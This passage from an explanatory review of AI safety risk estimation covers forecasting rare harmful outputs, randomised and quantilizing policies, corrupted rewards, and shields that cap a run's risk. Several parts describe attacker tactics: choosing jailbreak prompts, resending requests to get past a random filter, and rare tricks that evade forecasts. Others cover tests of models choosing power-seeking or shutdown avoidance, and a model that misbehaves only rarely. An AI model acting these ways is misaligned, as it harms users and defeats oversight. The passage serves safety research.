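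The researchers also tested whether the forecasts could help an attacker with a fixed budget choose between buying many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The attacker wanted the single most effective prompt. Following the forecasts led to the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

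### Forecasting misaligned choices

The second set of experiments involved no attackers. Companies adapt a model with a system prompt, which gives it standing instructions about its role and manner, and some instructions might accidentally make bad behaviour more likely. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts covering 21 fields of work and 15 tones of voice. They combined these with 107 two-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying important information to an outside location. They measured risk as the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose that option.

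The average error of 0.06 for worst-query risk overstates the method's accuracy, because it includes many questions on which some system prompt in the test had already led the model to prefer the bad option. On the questions where none had, which are the ones that need a forecast, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The method's advantage over the baseline was much larger for forecasts of behaviour frequency. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

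### Where the line goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tested the method on other models and on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They took prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst query was too low for all eleven models, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

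This is a narrow measure of harm, since it depends only on the first word of the reply. But the result contrasts with the original experiments, where forecasts tended to be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum explain how both can happen by dividing the forecast error into several parts.

Part of the forecast error is noise from fitting a line to so few points. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the slope from ten scores has a standard error of about a third. In the worked example, changing the slope by that much while keeping the risk at one in 1,000 fixed would move the forecast for one in 100,000 from 1.7% to about 0.5% or 4.4%. The formula i/(m + 1), which Schwarzer and Niekum inferred from the points plotted in the original paper, also makes the line rise too fast on average, and the effect grows with the length of the forecast. Jones and colleagues reported this pattern. A different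 formula could remove the average bias, but not the noise.

Another part of the error comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if high scores become rare more slowly than the line implies, and too high if they become rare more quickly. In an extreme case, there is a limit on how risky any query can be. For example, if a filter stops 99% of harmful answers to every query, no query can have a risk above 1%, but the line in the worked example passes 1% at about one query in 51,000 and keeps rising. Any upward-sloping line on this scale eventually forecasts near-certain failure for some query.

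The third part arises when the test lacks a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 5,000 uses a particular trick and has a 30% risk, while all others follow the line in the worked example. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing no such query. If it contains none, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1.7%, though the deployment would contain around 20 queries with a 30% risk. No choice of curve can fix this if the ordinary queries carry no information about the unusual ones. For the same reason, the extrapolation would fail for a model that deliberately misbehaved only on rare occasions.

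These errors don't reliably cancel out, and their direction can change even for one model. Schwarzer and Niekum repeated the offensive-word forecast for the smallest Qwen3 model on a larger set of toxic or flagged prompts, each time for a deployment ten times the size of the test. On average, the forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. A developer who corrected for the bias at one scale could therefore make the forecast worse at another.

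This is a reason to doubt Jones and colleagues' suggestion that forecasting for billions of queries would need "only" slightly more extrapolation. Their experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times as large as the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, which leaves far more room for the tail to bend or for new kinds of query to appear. Among other improvements, they suggest checking how well each type of tail fits and adding a margin of uncertainty to every forecast. Both seem necessary for an extrapolation that large.

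Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tuned models so that the highest scores in a large sample would lie close to the line fitted to a small one. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst risks. On toxic WildChat prompts, an early attempt ruined the models, which then replied mostly with asterisks. A later, gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2. The researchers also warn that a model trained on a risk score might lower the score without becoming safer, for example by moving the harmful part later in its reply.

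### New queries and new wordings

Angell and colleagues forecast the risk of unseen queries without fitting a line. They first estimate the risk of each test query with importance sampling, and let F(τ) be the share of test queries with a risk no higher than τ. If new queries come independently from the same source, the chance that at least one of n has a risk above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For instance, if 1% of test queries have a risk above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too.

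They tried this on their 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests, using a random 30% to forecast the rest. The forecasts matched the results well at several thresholds, but this was a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and with 25 paraphrases per request, nearly all the deployment queries were rewordings of requests that also appeared in the test set. Keeping all the paraphrases of a request on the same side of the split would have been a harder test.

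The formula also can't forecast a risk higher than any in the test. If no test query has a risk above τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. The Gumbel-tail method is designed for this situation. A developer could use the measured distribution for risk levels where the test has plenty of queries, and the Gumbel-tail line for higher levels.

Better estimates for individual queries might also improve the line. Angell and colleagues note that their estimates could replace the fixed sentences used in the original experiments, and Parulekar and Liu suggest a similar use for their splitting method. Neither group tested the combination.

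The choice of test queries matters so much because rewording a question can greatly change the estimated risk. On the question about xenophobic attitudes, the risk jumped for other models as well as Llama. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.02% in the original wording and 45% in the riskiest paraphrase. For Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. Angell and colleagues found shifts of several powers of ten across the benchmark.

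A benchmark with one wording per subject therefore isn't a random sample of what people will type, even if it covers every subject they will ask about. Its riskiest queries may rank highest only because of how they happen to be worded, and the forecaster would be extrapolating from those chance wordings. In their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues instead used up to 100,000 prompts about each question, but a single model wrote them all from the same instructions, so the forecast doesn't cover people who phrase things in ways that model never would.

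### When the queries change

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but note that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may start using it in new ways.

Adaptation by users can matter more than volume. In the worked example, the riskiest query in a deployment of 100,000 has a risk of about 1.7% and appears once. If someone notices that it works and posts it online, and it grows to 1% of the traffic, the same deployment would include 1,000 copies and about 17 harmful answers, even though the model and the risk of each individual query haven't changed. The original forecast implied only a 12% chance of at least one harmful answer.

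Schwarzer and Niekum tested a milder shift in their password game by drawing the test prompts from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. The squared forecast error more than quadrupled. They also prove that two distributions of risk can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by an arbitrarily large amount far enough into the tail. Test queries that closely match deployment queries on average may therefore still misrepresent the worst ones.

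Their analysis suggests a simple correction when a developer can bound the shift. If queries above any high level of risk are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, she can forecast as though the deployment were ten times larger. In the worked example, this raises the worst-query forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 6.5%. The correction covers only the shift, so the fitted line can still be wrong for the other reasons.

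Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, found that a model's probability of producing extremely long or repetitive answers depended substantially on the prompt distribution. They generated random prompts from different language models' vocabularies, and cautioned that the resulting figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in use.

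The best evidence on real traffic comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They compared these rates with the rates after release, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and several models in the GPT-5 series. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, while the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

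Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. Without those, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. For ordinary ChatGPT use, past conversations seem to be a reasonable guide to the next model's traffic, although the study excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation did better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

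Williams and colleagues estimate rates by counting, so they don't test the straight-line extrapolation. Eshra and colleagues point out that counting loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough. A developer could take realistic queries from a simulation of this kind, measure the risk of each and fit a line to the highest scores. But the factor of 2.5 is for the overall rate of a behaviour, while the line depends on the riskiest queries, which could change far more from one release to the next.

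## What happens to risk when a policy is randomised on purpose?

The randomness in the earlier sections was mostly a by-product of how language models generate text. Designers of decision-making systems sometimes add randomness deliberately, and one of the main reasons comes from the theory of sequential decisions. Its basic model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a reward for each action, and the probabilities of moving to each next state, which depend only on the current state and action. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

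A policy doesn't need to randomise in this basic model. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, note that some deterministic policy is always optimal for runs of a fixed length. A planner can find it by working backwards from the last step, choosing the best action in each state given the best choices afterwards. A random choice between actions earns the average of what they would earn separately, which can't exceed what the best action would earn.

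A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each action and caps the expected total cost of a run. Kalagarla and colleagues, citing Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook, point out that such a process may have no deterministic optimal policy.

Suppose a company can run its support agent in two ways. A cautious policy earns £4 per run and never causes a complaint, while a bold one earns £10 and causes an average of 0.2 complaints. The company allows an average of 0.1 complaints per run. If it has to pick one policy, it must pick the cautious one and earn £4. If it tosses a fair coin before each run, it earns an average of £7 with an average of 0.1 complaints, exactly the cap. In general, if the safe policy costs s, the unsafe one costs u and the cap k lies between them, the company should use the unsafe policy with probability

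(k − s)/(u − s).

The mixture satisfies the cap even though half the runs follow a policy that would break it if used alone. A single coin toss at launch to choose the policy for every run would have the same average, but over 10,000 runs it would give either no complaints or about 2,000.

### Left or right

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows how widely harm can vary when its average is capped. Its example has one state and two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state. Going right ends the run.

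Consider a policy with no memory, which goes left with the same probability x every time. It goes left x/(1 − x) times on average before it ends the run. To hold the expected damage at c, we set this equal to c and solve, which gives

x = c/(1 + c).

For c = 5, the policy goes left with probability 5/6. A run causes more than five units of damage if its first six choices are all left, which happens with probability (5/6)⁶, or 33%. Another 17% of runs go right immediately and have no damage or reward. Only 6.7% have exactly five units of damage. Runs that exceed five units average 11, because the expected further damage after the sixth unit is still five, the same as at the start of a run.

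A policy that remembers its damage can go left five times and then right. It has the same average reward and damage as the random policy, but every run ends with exactly five of each. Randomness is therefore only a substitute for memory in this example, and a poor one. (With a cap of 5.5, the policy with memory would need a coin too, to stop after five units in half the runs and six in the other half.)

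In a second version, going left always earns the reward but does damage only 60% of the time. The memoryless policy can now go left with probability 5/5.6, or 89%. The policy with memory keeps going left until it has done five units of damage. Both average 8.3 units of reward, but the memoryless policy earns nothing in 11% of runs, while the policy with memory always earns at least five units.

### Average, probability or every run

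Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object to caps on expected cost because a policy could satisfy such a cap even if every run included a violation, provided the violations were small or infrequent enough. They instead require that a run stay within a set of safe states from start to finish with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. Castellano and colleagues go further and require that no run exceed its damage allowance.

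The table applies all three kinds of limit to the original left-right example. The figures in the first and last rows follow from the paper's results, and the middle row uses the same arithmetic.

| Limit on damage | Best average reward without memory | Best average reward with memory |
|---|---|---|
| An average of at most 5 | 5 | 5 |
| At most a 10% chance of more than 5 | 2.1 | Unlimited |
| Never more than 5 | 0 | 5 |

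The "unlimited" entry shows a weakness of probability limits. A policy with memory can satisfy the limit by stopping at five units in 90% of runs, then go left a million times in the other 10%, doing about 100,000 units of damage on average. Like aggregate risk, a probability limit suits harms where the first violation causes nearly all of the loss, such as a fatal collision. For other harms, it should be combined with another limit, such as Duffey's limit on the average loss among the worst runs.

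The last row has a zero because any chance of going left, however small, leaves some chance of going left six times in a row. A policy without memory can satisfy the limit only by going right immediately. The same problem affects a language model that samples from its full vocabulary, since it could produce any sequence of tokens. If some sequence would break an every-run limit, the model can't satisfy that limit unless something else blocks the sequence, such as a shield, which checks each proposed action.

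Castellano and colleagues solve the memory problem by adding the remaining damage allowance to the state. For each action, they calculate the most damage that bad luck could cause if the agent chose as carefully as possible from then on. The agent may take the action only if its remaining allowance covers that amount. It can choose whichever permitted action earns the most.

This calculation needs to know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. The researchers therefore describe the allowance as cheap to learn. Their formula for the number of trials of each action in each state is

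(1/μ) × ln(2S²A/ε),

where μ is the smallest nonzero probability of any outcome, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and ε is the acceptable chance of missing an outcome. With 100 states, 10 actions, a 5% chance of missing something and outcomes as rare as one in a million, this comes to about 15 million trials for each of the 1,000 combinations. The method is cheap when every dangerous outcome is fairly common. Otherwise it faces the same difficulty as any test for rare failures, and the promise about every run is only as good as the list of possible outcomes.

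A designer can also limit the probability that a run contains any unsafe steps by capping the average number strictly enough. By Boole's inequality, if the expected number of unsafe steps in a run is at most δ, the chance that the run contains any is also at most δ. For a run of 100 steps and a δ of 1%, the average share of unsafe steps must be no more than one in 10,000.

The cap on expected unsafe steps can exclude policies that satisfy the probability limit. Suppose both limits are set to δ = 0.01, and 1% of runs enter an unsafe state and stay there for 50 steps. The policy meets the probability limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, which is 50 times the cap. Chen and colleagues prove that for long runs, using the cap instead of the probability limit loses at most about λδ in reward, where λ is the rate at which reward would rise if the designer relaxed the cap slightly.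 The loss is small if safety requires giving up little reward, but λ may be large if it requires giving up a lot. λ can also change with δ, so a small δ doesn't guarantee a small loss.

### Tossing a coin or choosing where to switch

The company in the first example tossed a coin because it could not tell which runs were likely to cause complaints. If it had known, it could have used the cautious policy for those runs and the bold one for the rest. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares these two approaches.

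The researchers start with two policies. The existing policy's probability of a bad outcome, averaged over all queries, exceeds a set limit. The fallback policy has a lower risk. Random mixing uses the fallback on each query with the same fixed probability. Targeted switching estimates how much the fallback would reduce each query's risk and uses it only where the estimated reduction exceeds a threshold. The researchers set both the mixing probability and the threshold using a separate sample of queries.

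In one experiment, a policy chose an action after a chest X-ray, such as prescribing antibiotics or ordering more tests. Each combination of action and diagnosis had a loss, and a loss of at least 4 counted as a violation. The existing policy had an 18% risk of violation and the fallback had a 6% risk. To keep the overall risk within the 10% limit, a random mix of the two had to use the fallback about two-thirds of the time.

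| Policy | Violation risk | Decisions changed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 18% | None | 1.23 |
| Random mixing | 10% | 22% | 1.07 |
| Targeted switching | 10% | 9% | 0.81 |

Random mixing changed only 22% of decisions because the two policies often agreed. Targeted switching changed fewer than half as many, and its average loss was lower than that of either policy alone (the fallback's was 1.01). In a simpler version with two actions, random mixing ordered tests for 44% of patients and targeted switching for 43%.

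Joshi and colleagues also sent exam questions to either a small language model or a much larger one that reasons at length before answering. With a 30% limit on wrong answers, random mixing sent 63% of questions to the larger model and targeted switching sent 48%. Across three limits, targeted switching saved 12% to 19% of the computation.

These results fit the theory better than they might seem to. The researchers prove that if queries vary enough that no single one makes up a noticeable share of the total, some deterministic switching rule is optimal and uses up the risk allowance exactly. The variation between queries makes randomisation unnecessary. With only a few possible states, as in the first example, the company may still need to randomise.

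Targeted switching depends on good estimates of which queries are risky. If the estimates miss a kind of query that the existing policy always mishandles, a deterministic rule will mishandle it every time. Random mixing would send some of those queries to the fallback, which might handle them correctly.

### Drawing from the top fraction

So far the designer has known what counts as harm, even if it was hard to measure. Quantilizers are meant for cases where the designer's instructions leave out some harms. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The motivating example is a system told to make money on the stock market. If its instructions don't mention market crashes, a system that simply maximises profit may cause one.

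A quantilizer makes a choice in four steps:

1. Start with a trusted base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by how well they serve the stated goal.
3. Keep the top fraction q, measured by base probability.
4. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a. The actions that remain have a total base probability of q, so the last step divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. The others get zero. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If each action has a hidden cost c(a), which can't be negative, then

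expected cost = Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a),

where P(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that draws from the top 1% has at most 100 times. The bound holds whatever the hidden cost is, so nobody has to identify it first.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the trades a person might make would cause a crash. If those trades have the highest expected profit, a maximiser will choose one. A quantilizer that draws at random from the top 1% of trades has at most a 1% chance of doing so.

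The bound depends on drawing the action at random. A rule that always picked the same action from the top 1% might pick one that a person would take once in a billion decisions, making it a billion times as likely as before. Targeted switching can replace random choice when the designer can estimate the risks, but here the designer randomises because they don't know which of the attractive actions are dangerous.

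Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives the reason for trusting the base distribution. People specifying a goal may forget to mention some failures, but they shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves. If people rarely cause some kind of harm, a quantilizer based on their behaviour can cause it at most 1/q times as often as they do. Carey also notes, crediting V. Kosoy, that under these assumptions quantilizers give the best guaranteed minimum performance.

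This result is strong if people already do the task well some of the time. But if only one in a million human plans would succeed, q has to be about that small, and the bound on hidden harm rises by a factor of a million. A base risk of one in a million then gives no assurance. For ambitious tasks, the designer would need either a much safer base distribution or one in which successful plans were more common. According to *Quantilization*, on the online forum LessWrong, the idea is more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

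### A plan or a series of choices

A quantilizer can choose a whole plan in one draw, or it can choose each step separately. Suppose it draws from the top fraction q at each of n steps. Each step is at most 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, given everything that happened before it. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it can grow by a factor of up to

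(1/q)ⁿ.

Any randomness in the outside world appears in both products and cancels out. If the hidden cost depends on the whole sequence, the expected cost can also be up to (1/q)ⁿ times the base figure. When the quantilizer ranks complete plans and draws one from the top fraction q, the bound is still 1/q, because it chooses only once.

For example, suppose some harm requires ten steps, and a person would take each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. A person would then cause the harm with a probability of one in 10 billion. If each step makes up the top 10% of options when it arises, a quantilizer that chooses step by step will take all ten with certainty. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of complete plans would cause the harm with a probability of at most one in a billion. An inspector who checked each step separately would see only actions that people take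 one time in ten.

Choosing step by step can keep the overall factor at 10 only if each draw is from a much larger fraction of the options. The table shows how large that fraction must be.

| Steps | Largest factor with the top 10% at each step | Fraction needed at each step to keep the factor at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 79% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 97.7% |

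Over 100 steps, the quantilizer can discard only the worst 2.3% of options at each step, so each step is little better for the task than the base policy's.

The bound does not compound when costs add up over unrelated choices. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refund requests, and its decision on one affects neither the circumstances nor the cost of any other. The expected cost of each decision is at most 1/q times its base cost, so the total expected cost is at most 1/q times the total base cost.

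Adding up the harm from each step isn't enough if earlier choices affect later situations. An agent might first choose whether to give itself administrator access, then whether to delete a database. Even if only the deletion is harmful, a quantilizer can make each of these actions 1/q times as likely, so the deletion can become (1/q)² times as likely overall. In general, the expected harm at step k can be up to (1/q)ᵏ times the base figure.

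In a Markov decision process whose costs depend only on the state, the planner can avoid this by requiring that the policy, on average, visits no state more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does. The total expected cost is then at most 1/q times the base cost, however long the run. These limits are linear in the visit frequencies, so a planner who knows the process can find the best policy by linear programming, as in constrained decision processes. The calculation covers the whole run, so the resulting policy may act differently in a given state than a separate quantilizer there would.

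Designers should not always quantilize over whole plans, because doing so can sacrifice performance. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to perform badly in repeated games, and a simple example shows why they might. Imagine 100 unrelated games in which the base policy's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing from the top 10% in each game raises the average score by 1.75 per game, while choosing from the top 10% of complete 100-game plans raises it by only 0.175 per game, because good and bad scores within a plan largely cancel out.

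If the hidden harms add up and the games are unrelated, both methods have the same tenfold bound, so separate draws are better. If the harm comes from a combination of moves, the bound for separate draws is 10¹⁰⁰, which is too large to offer any protection. The designer therefore has to know something about how harm accumulates, even though quantilizers were meant to avoid the need to specify the harm.

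### Hedging and unpredictability

A closely related reason to randomise is to hedge against a misleading reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that sees false rewards in some states, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold and stays there.

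Suppose observed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1% of states have false readings. An agent that goes to the state with the highest reading may choose a false one worth nothing. If the agent instead picks at random from the states with readings of at least 0.9, which are 10% of the total, at most a tenth of these can be false. The others are worth at least 0.9, so the average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The paper gives the best threshold as 1 − √f, where f is the share of states with false readings, which is 0.9 when f is 1%. The average loss approaches zero as f does.

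Choosing a state at random once is a good hedge on average, but each agent then stays in the state it drew. In the worst case, one agent in ten spends the rest of its time in a worthless state while the other nine do well. Drawing again at every step would spread the same average loss over all ten.

Game theory gives another reason to randomise, because an adversary can exploit a predictable rule. Suppose a company has enough staff to review 10% of the payments an agent makes. If it reviews only payments above £500, a thief who learns the rule can take £499 at a time and never face a review. If it selects payments at random, each theft has a 10% chance of review, whatever the thief knows. The chance of reviewing at least one of 20 thefts is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This works only if the company makes a fresh draw for each payment and keeps the result secret until the payment goes through.

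The same arithmetic can favour the attacker. Suppose a filter blocks each harmful request with 90% probability, independently of earlier attempts. Someone who can send the same request 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once. A deterministic filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests would block that request either every time or never, so resending it would achieve nothing, although rewording it might. Random review works against the thief because one detection can end the scheme, but a random filter offers much less protection if the attacker loses nothing when it blocks a request.

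## Can limits on single decisions keep a whole run within its risk limit?

Yes, and the simplest way is to divide the run's limit equally among its decisions. Suppose a run has n decisions and its probability of harm must not exceed d. If each decision has a risk of at most d/n, then by Boole's inequality the run's risk is at most n × d/n = d, whether or not the failures are independent.

But each decision's share of the risk limit soon becomes tiny. To stay within 1% over a million decisions, each decision can have a risk of at most one in 100 million. By the rule of three, a developer would need 300 million trials without a failure to support that figure.

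The shares could be only slightly larger if the failures were independent, but much larger if the failures tended to occur together. Each share could be as large as 1% if a single random draw determined the whole run.

Unequal shares are often more practical. An agent that repairs a website might make 10,000 decisions in a run, of which only 20 can do lasting damage, such as changing the live site. If the other 9,980 are harmless, a 1% limit for the whole run allows each of the 20 a risk of 0.05% instead of 0.0001%. If nobody knows how long the run will be, the operator can allow the i-th risky decision a risk of d/(i(i + 1)), where d is the limit for the whole run. These shares never add up to more than d, but they shrink quickly. With d at 1%, the first decision gets 0.5% and the hundredth gets about one in a million.

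All of this counts only the harm that each decision causes directly, not the later harm it makes more likely. Some shields account for that later harm by measuring how much each action would raise the risk of the rest of the run.

### Why a limit on each step is not enough

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields for Markov decision processes in which the designer knows the probability of every outcome. The designer can calculate each state's minimum risk, which is the probability of harm if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. A δ-shield blocks any action that would raise the minimum risk by more than a set ratio or, in another version, by more than a set amount.

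In one of their examples, an agent takes two steps, and at each it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of causing harm immediately. The run then ends with an unavoidable 10% chance of harm. The total risk is 10% if the agent takes no risky actions, 19% if it takes one and 27.1% if it takes two.

Suppose the limit for the run is 20% and the agent can take two risky actions, each of which alone raises the minimum risk from 10% to 19%. A shield that permits this rise will permit both actions, which together break the limit. A stricter shield will block both, even though the agent could take either one and stay within the limit. With 20 such steps instead of two, the first shield would permit a total risk of 89%.

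The total can grow like this because the comparison starts afresh at every step. When the agent reaches the second step, it has survived the first, so the calculation no longer includes the risk it took there.

A designer can guarantee that a run stays within its risk limit by dividing the spare risk among the steps. In the example, the limit is 10 percentage points above the minimum, so equal division again lets each of the two steps add five points. This would block both risky actions.

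Shields that limit the ratio have further problems. If the minimum risk is 20%, a shield that allows it to double will permit an action with a 40% risk, which breaks the limit in one step. If the minimum risk is zero, the same shield will block every action that adds any risk, because twice zero is zero.

### Why no shield can be both safe and unobtrusive

A shield with memory can do better, but Heck and colleagues prove that even a perfect memory isn't enough. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. In each room, it can take a safe action or one that always causes harm. The run ends after one action, and its risk limit is 50%.

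| Agent's policy | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both rooms | 0% | Yes |
| Risky in the left room only | 50% | Yes |
| Risky in the right room only | 50% | Yes |
| Risky in both rooms | 100% | No |

An ideal shield would bring every agent within the limit and never interfere with an agent that was already within it. The proof that no such shield exists is short:

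1. An agent that is risky only in the left room is within the limit, so the shield must allow the risky action there.
2. An agent that is risky only in the right room is also within the limit, so the shield must allow the risky action there too.
3. The shield bases its decision on the run so far and the agent's current proposal. It therefore can't distinguish an agent that is risky in both rooms from the two above, and must allow its action in whichever room it enters.
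4. That agent then causes harm with certainty, which breaks the limit.

The same argument works for any limit above zero and below 100%. For a limit of 1%, we can suppose that 98% of runs end harmlessly before the agent reaches either room. Being risky in one room then gives a total risk of 1%, and being risky in both gives 2%.

A limit of zero is different because every branch must then have zero risk, so the shield can check each one separately. Classical shields, which block any action that could lead to harm, are both safe and unobtrusive in this case.

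The difficulty is that a policy's risk is an average over everything that could have happened. When an agent enters the left room and takes the risky action, the record of the run doesn't show what it would have done in the right room. Its policy has a risk of 50% if it would have acted safely there and 100% if it would have taken the risky action. An evaluator could find out which by testing the agent in both rooms, but a shield of this kind has to work for any agent without knowing its policy.

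The agent's own random choices create a similar problem. An agent that takes the risky action half the time in each room has a total risk of 50%, which is within the limit. But in half its runs it does the same things as an always-risky agent, so its actions alone don't distinguish the two. The shields in the paper therefore check the probabilities the agent gave each possible action as well as the action it drew. A language model could word each action in many ways, so the shields would need the probability of the whole action, not of one wording. Someone using a hosted model may not have access to these probabilities.

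### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can have both properties, Heck and colleagues propose several that give up part of one or the other.

An optimistic shield calculates the risk as if the agent would act as safely as possible on every branch it doesn't take. For each choice, the shield calculates how much risk the action adds compared with the safest one, and multiplies this by the probability of having reached that point. It adds up the results and blocks risky actions once the total would exceed the spare risk.

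In the two-step example, the first risky action uses 9 of the 10 points of spare risk. The second would use another 8.1, which is 9 points times the 90% chance of getting that far, so the shield blocks it. In the two-room example, each risky action uses 50 points, exactly the amount available, and the shield allows both. An optimistic shield never interferes with an agent that stays within the limit, but it can let other agents exceed the limit.

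By contrast, a pessimistic shield calculates the total risk as if the agent would take as much risk as possible everywhere else. It allows a risky action only when the agent's safe choices have brought this worst case within the limit. In the two-step example, it blocks the first risky action because the agent might also take the second. Once the agent has acted safely at the first step, the total risk can't exceed 19%, so the shield allows the second risky action. In the two-room example, it blocks both risky actions. The limit always holds, but the shield may interfere with agents that would have stayed within the limit anyway.

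A saturated shield divides the limit between branches in advance. It might allow the risky action in the left room but never in the right, or allow it with probability up to 30% on the left and 70% on the right. Either way, the total risk is at most 50%, and the shield couldn't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. There are usually many saturated shields, and the limit on total risk gives no reason to prefer one to another, so the designer has to decide in which branches the risk is most useful.

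Heck and colleagues build shields of this type from records of an agent's behaviour. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then consider the agent's recorded choices one at a time. They allow a choice if even the riskiest policy that the shield would then permit is within the limit. The order matters because allowing one choice may leave too little room under the limit for a more useful choice considered later.

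They can also update the shield while the agent is in use, but only between runs. Suppose they began with both risky actions blocked and updated the shield during a run. If the agent entered the left room and proposed the risky action, the update would allow it, because the shield still blocked the risky action in the right room. The same would happen in the right room if the agent went there instead. Each updated shield would be safe if it stayed fixed for a whole run, but an agent that proposed the risky action in whichever room it entered would cause harm every time.

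### How the shields performed

The researchers tested the shields in four simulated environments: a slippery corridor, two drone-delivery maps and a power-management problem. They tried three agents and three limits in each. The table shows the results on the drone maps with a 20% limit for an agent that pursued its reward without regard for safety. The "recorded choices" shield used a million steps of the agent's past behaviour, and the "updated between runs" shield started with none.

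| Shield | Risk, smaller map | Actions allowed | Risk, larger map | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Limit on the rise at each step | 24.0% | ≈100% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 24.2% | ≈100% | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Recorded choices | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Updated between runs | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |

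The pessimistic shield was no more permissive than the classical one, even though the limit allowed a 20% risk. The two shields built from the agent's choices stayed within the limit while allowing three to five times as many of the agent's actions.

The shield that limited the rise in risk at each step did nothing useful on the smaller map. On the larger map, it kept the risk well below 20% and allowed more actions than any of the shields with a guarantee. It broke the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of environment, agent and limit. A designer who can measure the total risk for a particular agent might reasonably use such a shield, but its setting alone doesn't show whether it will be safe.

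Shields built from recorded choices did less well with an agent that acted at random. On the smaller drone map, with the same 20% limit, the shield allowed 72.2% of that agent's choices, no more than the classical shield. This is probably because long random runs rarely repeat, so a decision about one history seldom applies to another. A simpler shield that used only the current state allowed 81.2% of the random agent's choices, although it usually did worse with the other agents on the drone maps.

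A language-model agent may face the same difficulty, since two long conversations are rarely identical. An operator would need a way to group similar histories. She would also need to know the probability of every outcome of every action, which is possible for a simulated drone but not for an agent that uses the internet.

### A risk budget for irreversible actions

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a method for agents that create other agents to help with a task. The method doesn't require a complete model of the world. The helpers work at first in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can't cause the harm in question. When a helper asks to do something irreversible, such as deploying code, a separate program called a governor estimates the risk and counts it against a budget for the whole run. Wang calls this budget a risk escrow.

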